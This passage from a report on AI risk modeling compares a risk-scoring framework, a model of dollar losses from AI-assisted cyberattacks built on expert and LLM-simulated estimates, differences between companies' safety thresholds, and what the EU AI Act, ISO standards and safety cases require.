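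The likelihood scale has a more serious fault at the bottom, where it has no band for probabilities between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of 500 million deaths at one in a billion would get a risk level of 6 by rounding up to the nearest band and 0 by rounding down.

Despite its name, the framework is more like the railway engineers' scoring than a nuclear PRA. It has no large body of failure data and does not calculate a range around each result. After discussing its disagreements, a team records the highest remaining estimate, so the results are deliberately cautious. Unlike the railway method, the framework has no built-in link between its results and an accepted level of risk.

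Specialists from several high-risk fields reviewed the framework for clarity and consistency, and the workbook was in its first user tests when the paper appeared. Nobody had compared its predictions with outcomes. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of rare events are hard to validate and that other assessors may not arrive at the same levels. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call the approach robust and defensible in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, but their assessment is not independent because Wisakanto co-wrote that paper.

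### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate losses in dollars instead of bands. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each multiplies four quantities:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

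With invented figures, AI might affect ransomware attacks like this:

Without AI: 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $20 million

With AI: 120 × 25 × 0.08 × $200,000 = $48 million

Since these are quantities and not ratings, the result means that the loss has risen by a factor of 2.4. The logarithms of the separate increases show how much each one contributes, and the higher probability of success accounts for just over half of the rise.

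The models use two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure what an AI system can do. Experts consider the hardest task the system can solve and estimate how much such a system would help an attacker at each step. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons.

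That was too much work to repeat for all nine scenarios, so for the rest the team had a language model play five security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then drew values from the estimates thousands of times to produce a range of losses. Each draw used values from only one expert, so that an expert's consistently high estimates stayed together.

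With AI at the level of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. The two decreases were probably due at least partly to the method, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowered the average even where its best guess had hardly changed. The largest increase was for phishing, although neither set of tasks measures how well an AI system can manipulate people.

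In the ransomware scenario, which both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Small differences can also compound, since ten factors that are each 6 per cent too low nearly halve the product. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

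These comparisons test agreement, not accuracy, because nobody checked the predictions against later attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, as with the gap between human and simulated experts. Two experts who both call a risk "high" might never discover that their estimates differ tenfold.

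Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar product to compare AI companies' safety limits. They also adjust for how a company releases a model, because more people can misuse one that anyone may download and modify. Most of the cyber inputs are their own illustrative values. The starting point is also uncertain. One estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1 per cent increase could mean anything from $1 billion to $10 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a limit.

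### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices, so detection is not a separate factor. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most advanced models should use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate large-scale risks. Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define these methods and that specialists disagree about what they are.

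*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the code gives general examples of risk estimates but no specific guidance on showing uncertainty or several possible routes to harm. It warns that simplified scores could end the analysis too early. The code therefore doesn't specify whether to use ratings or probabilities. A developer who relied on an RPN would have to defend it as state of the art, which would be difficult because many specialists have criticised RPNs.

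The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It supplements existing car safety standards, including ISO 26262, which does not use the RPN. A supplier may still need an ordinary FMEA, with RPNs or action priorities, to satisfy a carmaker's contract.

Developers of general-purpose models usually set capability thresholds, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help, and add safeguards if a model crosses one. Murray and colleagues object that this approach does not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. The thresholds also differ between companies, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Anterola and colleagues compared company policies dated between April 2025 and February 2026. They found that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depended on what a model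 could do, Google DeepMind's depended on how much additional harm to expect, and Anthropic had none for cyberattacks.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers' safety policies include basic risk matrices, and some refer to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include a calculated probability, a test result or an expert's judgment, as long as the developer explains which claim each one supports.

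Wisakanto and colleagues see two weaknesses in safety cases for AI. One false claim can make the whole argument fail, and a developer may define the intended use so narrowly that the worst risks fall outside it. NASA's written arguments for keeping critical parts on the space shuttle had similar faults. An AI developer has to revisit its argument more often than NASA did, because a new version of the model or a new tool connected to it can invalidate the earlier tests.
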